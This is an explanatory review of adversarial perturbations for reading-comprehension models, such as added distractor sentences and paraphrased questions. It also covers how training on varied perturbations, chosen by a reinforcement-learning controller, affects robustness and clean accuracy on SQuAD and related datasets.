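# Using reinforcement learning to choose adversarial training data for question answering

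## How reading-comprehension models are misled, and why the choice of training examples matters

Reading comprehension is a natural language processing task in which a program answers a question using a given passage, called the context. In the extractive form, the answer is a span, a run of consecutive words from the passage. Neural networks came close to human scores within about two years of the first large dataset. Researchers then found that adding one irrelevant sentence to the passage, or rewording the question, could greatly lower the networks' scores. A rule that alters an example in this way is called a perturbation.

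Adding perturbed examples to the training data makes a model harder to mislead, but only up to a point. A model trained on one kind of perturbation can still be weak against a close variant, and its accuracy on ordinary questions may drop. It therefore matters which perturbations are included and in what amounts. Some researchers have used reinforcement learning to decide this, a family of methods in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward.

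### The task, the datasets and the scores

Most of this work uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, paid crowdworkers to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and to highlight the answer to each. One passage describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity"; the question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". Later papers mostly use version 1.1.

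The two standard scores are exact match (EM), the share of answers identical to a reference answer, and F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the fraction of the model's words that occur in the reference and R is the fraction of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer. Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and the model returns "movement of the monsoon trough", a pair that Rajpurkar and colleagues give as a typical disagreement between two people. Both scores ignore punctuation and articles, so the model's answer counts as four words. Two of them are in the reference (P = 0.5), and both of the reference's words are in the answer (R = 1). F1 is therefore 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7 out of 100, while EM is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the final score is the average over all questions. A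 wrong name that shares no words with the right one scores 0 on both measures.

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its passage. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) identified this guarantee as a root cause of fragile models, because a model can pick the span that looks most related to the question without checking that the passage supports it. For SQuAD 2.0, they added 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer, each with a plausible wrong answer in the passage. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty against hunting whales. The passage mentions the treaty but doesn't name it, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which the passage also mentions. On such questions, a model gets full marks for abstaining and zero for any other response. About half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a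 program that always abstains gets 48.9 F1. The best model they tried scored 85.8 F1 on version 1.1 and 66.3 on version 2.0, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Two more datasets that matter later come from other kinds of text. For *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016), crowdworkers wrote 119,633 questions on 12,744 CNN articles after seeing only the headline and summary points, so the questions reuse less of the article's wording, and 9.5% of them have no answer in the article. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* by taking about 95,000 questions and answers from trivia and quiz-league websites, then searching Wikipedia and the web for documents containing the answer. Those documents are long, averaging 2,895 words, and some contain the answer's words without answering the question.

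A model trained on SQuAD can be tested in three ways. Clean accuracy is its performance on unaltered SQuAD questions. Out-of-domain accuracy is its performance on unaltered questions from other sources, such as news. Adversarial robustness is its performance on perturbed questions. A training method can raise one of these measures while lowering another.

### One added sentence

Adversarial examples come from image recognition, where a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can change a network's label. Text has no real equivalent, since altering a single word may alter the meaning. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) makes use of this. It leaves the question and the original passage unchanged and adds a distractor, a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. Its main procedure, AddSent, has four steps.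 An example question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Alter the question so that it asks about something else. The program swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and swaps names and numbers for similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Invent a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang fixed one fake answer in advance for each of 26 types. Here it is "Central Park".
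3. Turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written grammatical rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers repair the grammar and discard any sentence that is ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer. This can leave several versions. AddSent tries each on the model under test, keeps the one that produces the worst answer, and appends it to the end of the passage.

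In the paper's best-known example, the question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A strong model of the time correctly answered John Elway. After a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean and "Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added to the passage, the model answered Jeff Dean.

Adding an adversarial sentence to the passage lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4, and none of them was robust. When the main test models changed from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer was inside the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

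The models' drop in F1 would mean little if the added sentences misled people too, so Jia and Liang gave the same questions to crowdworkers. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent, but AddSent takes the worst result over up to five versions of each question, so it also counts occasional mistakes that people would make whatever the passage contained. AddOneSent is a fairer test because it adds one approved sentence at random, without consulting the model. On AddOneSent, human F1 fell 3.4 points to 89.2, while the average for the sixteen 2017 models fell nearly 29 points to about 46.6 (calculated from their individual scores).

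The models' successes make it fairly clear why they failed on other questions. They were misled less often when the question repeated a phrase from the passage word for word. In 41.5% of one model's successes, the question shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of its failures. The models were also misled less often on short questions, where changing one word leaves little overlap between the question and the distractor. Both patterns fit a model that matches words without checking the sentence's meaning. Jia and Liang call this overstability, where the model treats two sentences as equivalent although a small edit has changed the meaning.

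The models behind these scores are long out of use, but distraction is still a problem. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that language models still "easily lose their way in noisy contexts". *Bactrainus* (2025) tested two sizes of the Llama 3.1 language model, first with only the supporting sentences and then with all candidate paragraphs. With all the paragraphs, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 17.32 F1 points and the 70-billion-parameter model lost 21.43, so scale alone did not solve the problem. *EXCISE* (2026) found that, on medical questions with a distracting sentence planted in the case, blocking that sentence changed 31–42% of answers, while blocking an ordinary sentence changed 8–10%.

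### Why one template makes poor training data

Jia and Liang also tried to fix the problem by training on distractors. They generated a raw distractor for every training question (steps 1 to 3, without the crowdworkers) and trained BiDAF, a widely used network at the time, on the original and altered examples together. F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while clean F1 fell only from 75.8 to 75.1. They then tested the retrained model on AddSentMod, which uses a different list of fake answers and puts the distractor at the start of the passage. It scored 39.2, barely above the 34.3 of the model trained only on the original examples. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a short list of names.

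AddSentMod changes two things at once, so that result does not show which change hurt performance. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated the two changes. They used a stronger version of BiDAF and built a new generator, AddSentDiverse. Unlike AddSent, it inserts the distractor at a random place in the passage and picks the fake answer at random from all SQuAD training answers of the right type, so a question about a place no longer always gets the same city. Perturbed examples made up 20% of the training data in both adversarial conditions. The table gives F1 for each training set (rows) on each test set (columns).

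| Training data | Clean questions | AddSent (distractor last) | Distractor first | Distractor at random | AddSentMod (first, new fake answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

As the middle row shows, moving the distractor from the end of the passage to the beginning lowers the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, although the sentences are of the same kind. Changing the fake answers as well lowers it by another 5.1, so the model had mainly learned the distractor's position. The AddSentDiverse-trained model scores 2.6 points lower on AddSent itself, where relying on position would have helped, but it scores about the same wherever the distractor is placed.

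A separate experiment varied only the position of the distractor during training. The last two rows come from a follow-up in the paper's appendix.

| Position of the distractor in training | F1, distractor last in test | F1, distractor first in test |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Last | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |
| Always third sentence | 75.47 | 72.79 |
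| Always sixth sentence | 77.73 | 64.42 |

Wang and Bansal explain the pattern by what a model can learn about the distractor's position. Let X be that position counted from the front of the passage and Y the position counted from the back. A network that reads in both directions can learn how both are distributed in the training data. In a passage of n sentences, it can then rate how likely sentence a is to be the distractor by adding P(X = a) and P(Y = n − a). If the distractor always came last in training, the rating is highest for the last sentence. If its position was random, the rating is nearly the same for every sentence, so the network has to use something in the sentence itself. Wang and Bansal used this account to predict the last two rows before running those experiments. SQuAD passages typically have three to seven sentences, so a distractor placed sixth in training is usually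 near the end, and they expected the model to do much better when the test distractor was also at the end. It did better by 13 points. They expected only a slight imbalance when the training distractor was placed third, and the results matched.

The list of fake answers mattered less. With distractors already in varied positions, a model trained on the fixed list lost 3.7 points when the test switched to a new list (77.37 to 73.65), while a model trained on varied fake answers lost 0.4 points.

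Random placement scores 76.95 and 77.45 in the first table but 76.33 and 77.38 in the second, for what the paper describes as the same recipe, so I would not read anything into a difference of half a point. Random placement beats placement in the middle of the passage by more than that, and the difference between first and last placement is beyond doubt. A more serious limit is that all of these tests belong to the AddSent family, so they show only that varied distractors protect against other distractors constructed the same way.

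In a parallel case, Rajpurkar and colleagues compared unanswerable questions written by people with ones that a program made from ordinary SQuAD questions by swapping names, numbers and antonyms, much as AddSent does in its first step. Their best model scored 89.6 F1 when trained and tested on data with the program-made questions, but only 67.6 with the human-written ones. Fixed rules leave traces that a network can learn to detect, so a high score after training on rule-made questions may reflect little more than detecting those traces.

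Training with AddSentDiverse also lowered clean F1 in Wang and Bansal's main experiment, from 84.65 to 83.49. They recovered most of this loss by changing the model. For each word, they added one indicator for whether a synonym occurs in the other text (the passage for a question word, the question for a passage word) and another for whether an antonym does. With these indicators, the adversarially trained model scored 84.49 on clean questions and 78.91 on AddSent. The indicators made almost no difference without adversarial training, when the model scored 84.62 and 44.60. The fix is somewhat tailored to the test, since both the indicators and AddSent's antonyms come from WordNet. Still, the result suggests that the loss of clean accuracy is avoidable, and that the training examples and the model's ability to use them both matter.

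The term adversarial training also refers to a different technique, which changes a model's word vectors instead of its training text. A neural network first converts each word into a vector of numbers, its embedding. At each training step, the program computes g, the gradient of the model's error with respect to these vectors, which gives the direction of shift that raises the error fastest. It moves the vectors by ε·g/‖g‖, where ε sets the size of the shift, and trains the network on the original and shifted versions together. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019) applied this to BERT, a network pretrained on large amounts of text, along with a variant that needs no labelled answers. F1 rose from 91.4 to 92.4 on clean data, from 61.0 to 63.5 on AddSent and from 71.1 to 72.5 on AddOneSent. The paper attributed the gains on distractors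 largely to better clean performance and found little added robustness. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) reported a somewhat larger effect for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Its AddSent score rose from 59.7 to 63.2, and to 64.7 with a version that gives every occurrence of a word in the passage the same shift, and does likewise in the question. AddSentDiverse had improved Wang and Bansal's model by 34.5 points on the same kind of test, though its training sentences closely resemble the test sentences, which gives it an advantage in this comparison. Even so, shifting word vectors is no substitute for showing the model distractors, although it does improve clean accuracy.

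### Which perturbations, how often, and at what cost

Pretraining did not solve the problem. Maharana and Bansal (2020), in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, trained RoBERTa on SQuAD 2.0 and inserted AddSentDiverse distractors into the test passages, which lowered F1 from 81.17 to 65.50. They then trained the model on an equal mixture of a wider set of perturbations, including paraphrases. This made it more robust to most of the perturbations they tested, but lowered F1 on clean data by 2.34 points.

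That is twice the loss Wang and Bansal had seen. Two differences may have contributed: the perturbations were more varied, and there was one perturbed example for every original, where Wang and Bansal had used one for every four. This ratio, the augmentation dose, has to be chosen, and so does the share of each perturbation within it. An equal split is not necessarily best, because it gives a perturbation that teaches the model something useful the same share as one that mostly adds noise. The best shares may also differ between a model meant for Wikipedia and one meant for news.

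Trying settings by hand is slow because evaluating each mixture requires training a model on it. With half a dozen perturbations, combinations of them, and a range of probabilities for each, there are far too many possible mixtures to test one at a time. The practical problem is to find, in a limited number of training runs, which perturbations to use and how often, so that the model becomes more robust without losing accuracy on clean data.

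## Building the perturbations and the fixed mixture

To assemble perturbations for the mixture, Maharana and Bansal started with AddSentDiverse, which inserts one distractor at a random place in the passage, and added three more ways of building distractors and two ways of paraphrasing. These methods change different parts of an example, so each requires a separate decision about what the correct answer is after the change.

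Jia and Liang define an adversary as a function that takes an example (p, q, a), made up of a passage, a question and an answer, and returns a new example (p′, q′, a′). The new example is valid if a person would judge a′ to be the correct answer to q′ given p′. AddSent changes only the passage, from p to p + s, where s is the added sentence, so its examples are valid as long as s does not contradict the correct answer. Maharana and Bansal also change the question, the sentence that holds the answer and, in one case, the answer itself.

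### What happens to the answer

One of Jia and Liang's examples can illustrate all the perturbations. A passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla reports that in January 1880 his uncles raised "enough money to help him leave Gospić for Prague". The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", and the answer is Prague. The distractor in the first row is from Jia and Liang, and the other alterations were written by hand to illustrate the rules.

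| Perturbation | Change to the example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| AddSentDiverse | The passage gains "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." | Prague |
| AddKSentDiverse | The passage gains the same sentence and, somewhere else, "Tadakatsu moved to the village of Boston in 1881." | Prague |
| AddAnswerPosition | The passage gains "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Prague in 1881." | Prague, in the original sentence only |
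| InvalidateAnswer | The passage loses the sentence about Prague and gains the Chicago sentence | No answer |
| PerturbAnswer | "Enough money to help him leave" becomes "sufficient money to assist him leave" | Prague |
| PerturbQuestion | The question becomes "Where did Tesla move in 1880?" | Prague |
| Distractor and paraphrase | The passage gains the Chicago sentence and the question changes as above | Prague |

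AddKSentDiverse runs the AddSentDiverse generator more than once on the same question and inserts each sentence at its own random position. With several distractors, a model can no longer rely on the passage containing exactly one odd sentence. The insertions don't change the answer's wording, but they may shift its location, and SQuAD stores an answer as text plus the position of its first character. The Chicago sentence, for example, is 48 characters long with its following space. If it is inserted before the answer, the program has to add 48 to the stored position, or the label will point at the wrong words.

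In AddAnswerPosition, the distractor contains the real answer. A model that took "Prague" from the sentence about Tadakatsu would get full marks under ordinary F1, so Maharana and Bansal also check the answer's location and count a span from the distractor as wrong. This mistake matters to someone who wants to know which sentence supports the answer, though not to someone who only wants the name of the city. The distractor's effect also depends on where it appears in the passage.

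InvalidateAnswer is the only rule on the list that changes the label. It deletes the sentence with the answer, inserts a distractor and relabels the question as unanswerable, so it needs a dataset that allows abstaining, such as SQuAD 2.0. The new label is correct only if no other sentence gives the answer. In the Tesla passage, the remaining sentences mention Charles-Ferdinand University and the Czech language but not Prague, so "no answer" is correct, even if a well-informed reader could guess the city.

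PerturbAnswer rewrites the sentence containing the answer without changing the answer's words. For a content word in that sentence, it looks up neighbours in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. It tries each neighbour in place of the original word, keeps the sentence that a language model rates as most natural, and moves to the next word.

PerturbQuestion uses a paraphrase network from *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* by Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018). They took a large collection of English sentences with Czech translations and machine-translated the Czech back into English, which gave more than 50 million paraphrase pairs. A parser labelled the grammatical structure of each sentence, and the network learned to rewrite a sentence into a requested structure. The user specifies only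 the top two levels of this structure in a template, and a second network fills in the rest. Maharana and Bansal apply the paraphrase network to questions because it tends to lose parts of the long sentences found in passages.

Distractors test for overstability, described earlier, in which a model treats two different statements as the same. Paraphrases test for the opposite fault, oversensitivity, in which a model treats two wordings of the same thing as different. Combining the two can make both faults worse. In the last row of the table, the distractor still contains "moved to the city" from the original question, while the true sentence has no form of "move", so a model that matches words is likely to prefer the distractor. Maharana and Bansal report that mixing distractors with paraphrases compounds the damage.

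None of these rules requires querying the task model, so a program can build the perturbed examples once and reuse them. Jia and Liang also tried AddAny, which does query the model. It starts from ten random common words and replaces them one at a time, keeping whichever word most lowers the model's expected F1. The resulting strings lowered the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 6.7, while AddSent lowered it to 31.3. But the search can take thousands of queries for one example, and the strings are much less effective against other models. Strings built against a single BiDAF network left it with 4.8 F1, while the other three models scored between 46.4 and 60.5 on them. AddSent sentences chosen against the same network left the other three between 32.7 and 37.4. For a training set of this size, rules like AddSent's are the practical option.

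### When a distractor answers the question

A program sometimes builds a distractor that accidentally answers the question. Jia and Liang checked 100 AddSent examples that had misled a BiDAF model. In one, the program replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which was meant to change the question's meaning but didn't, so the added sentence gave a second, contradictory answer to the original question. They also found seven minor grammatical errors, such as "are" in a sentence saying that the Alaskan Archipelago "are made up almost entirely of hamsters".

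One bad sentence in 100 is a good result, but crowdworkers had already repaired and filtered these sentences. Doing the same for a whole training set would be too expensive, so the raw distractors used in training probably contain more mistakes. Even the filtered test set has some. Wang and Bansal examined the remaining AddSent errors of their best model and found 46 wrong answers inside the distractor. Some of those distractors did answer the question, so the model was marked wrong even though it had read the passage correctly.

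In training, such a sentence also affects what the model learns. Suppose the swaps fail and the generator inserts "Tesla moved to the town of Chicago in 1880", while the label remains Prague. An extractive model gives each word one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it. Training reduces −ln P(start) − ln P(end) at the labelled positions. If the model gives Chicago 0.6 and Prague 0.3 for both start and end, the loss is −2 ln 0.3, or about 2.4. Raising both of Prague's probabilities to 0.9 would reduce the loss to about 0.2.

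Training therefore shifts probability away from Chicago, although the inserted sentence answers the question more directly than the original sentence does. The model can reduce its loss on such examples by giving less probability to answers in any sentence that closely matches the question. That would hurt accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions because, as Wang and Bansal point out, most answers are in sentences that resemble the question. Mislabelled distractors may thus cause some of the drop in clean accuracy, though nobody in this line of work seems to have measured how much.

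The same fault is worse under InvalidateAnswer, which removes the original sentence. The faulty distractor is then the only statement about where Tesla moved in 1880, and it plainly answers the question, but the example is still labeled unanswerable. Enough examples like this would teach the model to abstain on questions it could answer.

Random placement can also spoil an example even when the distractor is harmless. The next sentence in the Tesla passage begins "Unfortunately, he arrived too late to enroll". If the sentence about Tadakatsu is inserted just before it, "he" appears to mean Tadakatsu, and the passage no longer clearly supports an answer to why Tesla did not enrol. Jia and Liang kept their distractors out of the middle of the passage partly for this reason. AddSentDiverse uses random placement despite this risk so that the model cannot learn to expect the distractor in a fixed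 position.

### What the quality checks can catch

Maharana and Bansal filter their distractors with a semantic-difference test. A distractor passes only if it lacks at least two of the original sentence's content phrases, such as names, nouns, verbs and adjectives. They inspected 100 pairs of original and distractor sentences and found that the test worked for 96.

With a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 90% and 98%. The larger problem is that the test compares words. It counts "Islamic" as different from "Muslim" and "relocated" as different from "moved", so a sentence can pass with its meaning intact. A sentence can also differ substantially from the original and still answer the question. "Tesla spent 1880 settling into his new home in Chicago" shares few words with the sentence about the uncles' money, but it would be a very bad distractor because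 it answers the question. The 96% is evidence that the filter detects differences, but only indirect evidence that the label is right.

In a more direct test on 96 perturbed samples, people gave the correct answer 85.6% of the time, which shows that most of the examples remained answerable. The sample is again small, and if the answers were independent, the uncertainty range would be roughly 77% to 91%. People also make mistakes on unaltered questions, as Jia and Liang's crowdworkers did. The remaining 14.4% therefore includes ordinary human error as well as spoiled examples, so the share of bad labels is probably smaller. The overall average could also hide a weak perturbation among good ones, and independent evidence indicates that the paraphrases are weaker than the distractors.

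Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the neighbour lists used in word-swap attacks like PerturbAnswer. The lists came from a version of GloVe adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee used WordNet to sort the 30 nearest neighbours of words that a published attack had replaced in news stories. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the sense the sentence required, 1.01 were synonyms in another sense, 1.55 were other forms of the same word, and 27.22 were none of these.

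WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" as synonyms of "recommend", but only "commend" fits in "I highly recommend it", because "urge" matches a different sense. Taking synonyms from WordNet instead of GloVe therefore does not ensure that a replacement keeps the original sense. In 4,140 examples from an attack that uses WordNet synonyms, Chiang and Lee found that only 20.2% of 26,600 replacements matched the sense of the original word.

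Their standard is strict, since a word outside WordNet's synonym sets may still work in context, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that two synonym attacks often changed the meaning, and that 38% of the perturbations introduced grammatical errors. When the researchers tightened the limits until the examples agreed with human judgement, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. *Double Perturbation* (2021) found milder effects. Its annotators judged the sentiment of a text before and after a synonym swap, and their judgement stayed the same for 85% of the original examples and 71% of the examples constructed to be vulnerable to such swaps. But sentiment is a coarse measure, because a review can stay positive while a fact in it changes.

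This may apply only partly to PerturbAnswer. These attacks choose words that make a classifier fail, while PerturbAnswer chooses words that a language model rates as natural. That should remove many of the ungrammatical sentences, but a natural sentence can still differ in meaning from the original. PerturbAnswer also never changes the answer's own words. Replacing "help" with "assist" in the Tesla sentence makes the grammar worse, but Prague is still the only city he moves to. A clumsy swap therefore does less harm to the answer label than it might to the label of a film review, unless it changes a word the question depends on.

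Questions can tolerate less change in wording. Iyyer and colleagues had three crowdworkers rate each of 100 outputs of their paraphrase network, and 62.3% were judged grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% not paraphrases. Translation into Czech and back did about as well, with 17.7% in the last group, so control over structure is not mainly to blame. One failure turned a remark that someone seems "to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "look at the time the thief comes." If a question loses its date or its question word like this, it becomes a different question, and the old label no longer applies. Maharana and Bansal discard some of the worst candidates by ranking several by their similarity to the original question. However, they compare averages of word vectors, which are not very sensitive to word order or to who did what.

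### Scores before and after training on the uniform mixture

The uniform mixture is the simplest way to use the perturbations. Each training example gets one perturbed copy, with every perturbation equally likely. Maharana and Bansal trained RoBERTa-base, the smaller of the two standard RoBERTa models, on SQuAD 2.0 with and without these copies. The table gives F1 for the clean questions and for the two attacks that lowered the original model's score most.

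| Test questions | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 only | Trained with the uniform mixture | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.17 | 78.83 | −2.34 |
| AddKSentDiverse | 45.31 | 79.44 | +34.13 |
| PerturbQuestion | 43.67 | 60.91 | +17.24 |

Before this training, a single AddSentDiverse distractor lowered the model's score by 15.67 points, and more than one lowered it by 35.86. A test with only one distractor therefore understates how easily the model could be misled.

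After training, several distractors did not lower the model's score, which was 0.61 points higher with them than on clean questions. Distractors should not make a passage easier, so treating this small advantage as real would be a mistake. It may be ordinary variation between test sets. The model may also have learned to recognise and skip the generator's sentences, which are often clumsy. Such robustness would not extend to a well-written misleading sentence.

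PerturbQuestion had started at nearly the same score as AddKSentDiverse, but training closed only about half of the gap, leaving the model 17.92 points lower on reworded questions than on clean ones. Rewording may be a harder problem, because a question can change in many more ways than a distractor template can. Alternatively, some of the reworded questions may be broken, and training can't help with those.

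A rough calculation gives the second reading some support. Suppose that 18.3% of the rewritten questions no longer ask the same thing, as in the crowdworkers' ratings for Iyyer and colleagues, and that the model gets all of them wrong. If it does as well as usual on the rest, it scores 0.817 × 78.83, or 64.4, not far above the 60.91 it reached. The highest achievable score is probably above 64.4, because ranking the candidates removes some bad paraphrases, and abstaining is usually still right for a garbled version of a question that had no answer. Even so, part of the remaining gap must come from the test itself.

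The correct response to InvalidateAnswer is always to abstain, so a program that abstained on every question would score 100. The original model scored 77.75, only 3.42 points below its clean score, but this small drop doesn't necessarily mean the attack is weak. A high score can come from careful reading or from abstaining too often. Only the score on answerable questions can distinguish the two, so the clean score is needed to interpret the InvalidateAnswer score.

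Maharana and Bansal ran the same before-and-after comparison with a model trained on NewsQA. The scores for individual attacks do not transfer directly between the datasets, especially for InvalidateAnswer. Unanswerable questions are rarer in NewsQA, so a model trained on it gets less training in abstaining.

### Attacks that were absent from training

In the uniform mixture, the model trains on the same perturbations it is later tested on. Maharana and Bansal also trained on AddSentDiverse alone and tested on other attacks, to see whether the training helps against perturbations the model has not seen.

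| Attack in the test | F1, trained on SQuAD 2.0 only | F1, trained with AddSentDiverse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddKSentDiverse | 45.31 | 76.52 | +31.21 |
| InvalidateAnswer | 77.75 | 70.91 | −6.84 |

Training on AddSentDiverse, which adds one distractor, improved the model by 31.21 points on AddKSentDiverse, which adds several. The uniform mixture, which included AddKSentDiverse itself, improved it by 34.13 points. The two perturbations therefore largely duplicate each other, and a mixture that gives each a full share may be wasting one of those shares. This is a fairly easy test of transfer, though, because the two perturbations use the same generator and differ only in the number of sentences they add.

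InvalidateAnswer uses that generator too, but here the training hurt performance. A likely reason is that AddSentDiverse always leaves the true answer in the passage, so the model learns to skip the distractor and pick another span. When InvalidateAnswer has removed the true answer, a model trained this way still picks another span when it should abstain. The generator may strengthen this tendency because it needs a real answer to choose a fake one of the same type. If its distractors mostly appear with answerable questions, their presence becomes a sign that an answer exists.

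The models trained on AddSent had gained little when the distractor moved, whereas this model did worse than if it had never seen a distractor. Adding InvalidateAnswer to the mixture is the obvious remedy, but too much of it could teach the model to abstain needlessly. The right share depends on what else is in the mixture, so rating each perturbation separately and adding up the ratings won't work.

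*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) offers a way to interpret such results. The method is to fine-tune a trained model on a small number of examples from a difficult test set and see whether it adapts. If it does, the original training data probably had a gap. If the test stays difficult, the weakness may be more fundamental. When the method was applied to several datasets, including the AddSent examples, some stopped being challenging after slight exposure while others remained hard. By this logic, the weakness to multiple distractors looks like a gap in SQuAD, unlike the weakness to reworded questions. The comparison is loose, because one perturbed copy for every original is much more than slight exposure, and broken paraphrases would also keep a test difficult.

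### What a fair fixed baseline must hold constant

The uniform mixture is the baseline that any learned choice has to beat. To isolate the effect of choosing perturbations, the comparison must hold other factors equal. The easiest to overlook is dose, the number of perturbed copies added per example. The uniform mixture adds exactly one, while a learned augmentation policy sets a probability for each of its entries and so can add fewer. If, for illustration, the clean loss of 2.34 points grew in proportion to the dose, a policy that added half as many copies would recover 1.17 points even if it picked its perturbations at random. A fair baseline is therefore a uniform mixture at the same dose as the learned policy. An even better baseline would be the best of several uniform mixtures at different doses, chosen on development data, which requires searching over only a single number.

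Adding examples also increases the number of training updates. With N original examples, a dose of d, batches of B examples and E passes through the data, the network makes E × N(1 + d) / B updates. A dose of 1 therefore doubles the number of updates. Any improvement over the unaugmented model on clean or out-of-domain questions could come from the additional updates.

Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, tested this explanation on text classification. They first tuned the unaugmented model properly, stopping training only after 50 passes without improvement, where earlier work had often stopped much sooner. This alone raised BERT's score from a published 48.6 to 66.8 on one task and from 79.4 to 91.6 on another, though it made no difference on a third. They then included a control named Copy, which adds unaltered duplicates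 of the training examples, so that it matches the augmented sets in size but contains no new text. The table shows average scores over five tasks and 15 runs, starting from about 10 or 20 examples and adding ten more for each one.

| Material added to the training set | Starting from 10 | Starting from 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Unaltered copies | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| Random word edits | 50.9 | 57.8 |
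| Paraphrases from a small language model | 51.1 | 57.2 |
| Translation into German and back | 48.8 | 57.4 |
| New sentences from ChatGPT, given three examples | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| Real examples held back from the dataset | 66.1 | 70.7 |

Editing and paraphrasing did no better than duplication, but new sentences helped. Piedboeuf and Langlais conclude that the older forms of augmentation had mostly made up for training that stopped too early.

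Their training sets were tiny compared with SQuAD, so a network trained on SQuAD is less likely to have had too few updates. The objection also doesn't apply to the gains on distractors, because duplicates of clean passages contain no distractors and it is hard to see how they could raise F1 on AddKSentDiverse from 45.31 to 79.44. It does apply to clean and out-of-domain accuracy, where the differences are a few points at most and PerturbAnswer and PerturbQuestion do much the same thing as the edits that failed here. A Copy control would be easy to add for question answering by replacing every perturbed example with its unaltered original and keeping the rest of the training the same.

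The uniform mixture also needs as many tuning attempts as the learned policies. Maharana and Bansal ran an additional search over training settings for their learned policies. Such a search tends to produce a better score even when the settings make no real difference, because it keeps the best of several noisy runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 F1 points, the best of five runs will average about 0.6 points above the mean, and the best of ten about 0.8. The final comparison should use questions that weren't used to choose the best run.

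## Training a controller to choose the mixture

A researcher can try many mixtures of perturbations and keep the one that produces the best model, rather than giving every perturbation an equal share. With reinforcement learning, a small neural network called the controller proposes each mixture and learns from the score of the model trained on it.

The controller outputs an augmentation policy, which is a short list of sub-policies. Each sub-policy specifies one or two perturbations and the probability of applying them. In reinforcement learning, "policy" usually means the rule a program uses to pick its actions. Here the controller is that rule, and the augmentation policy is the action it picks.

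### The search loop, from images to dialogue

Maharana and Bansal repeat five steps:

1. The controller samples an augmentation policy.
2. A program applies the policy to the training data and adds the perturbed copies to the originals.
3. The task model, which is the question-answering model, trains on the enlarged dataset.
4. The program measures the task model's F1 on a development set, a group of questions outside the training data. This number is the reward.
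5. A learning rule adjusts the controller so that choices with a high reward become more likely and choices with a low reward less likely.

The loop comes from work on designing neural networks. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a controller to write out the description of an image-recognition network, one setting at a time. They trained each network and used its accuracy as the controller's reward. They tried 12,800 designs, training 800 networks at once on 800 graphics processors (GPUs).

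*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) kept the controller but had it choose image alterations instead of network settings. A policy has five sub-policies of two operations each, and each operation has its own probability and strength. One sub-policy for photographs of house numbers shears the image with probability 0.9 at strength 7 out of 10, then inverts the colours with probability 0.8. With 16 operations, 10 strengths and 11 probabilities, there are (16 × 10 × 11)¹⁰, or about 2.9 × 10³², possible policies. The controller specifies a policy in 30 decisions, and it sampled about 15,000 policies for each dataset. It learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can shift the controller's probabilities.

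Each sampled policy required training a network from scratch, so the researchers searched on a smaller task. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs, they used 4,000 images and a small network. The search still took about 5,000 GPU hours. They then combined the five best policies into one and used it to train larger networks on all the images.

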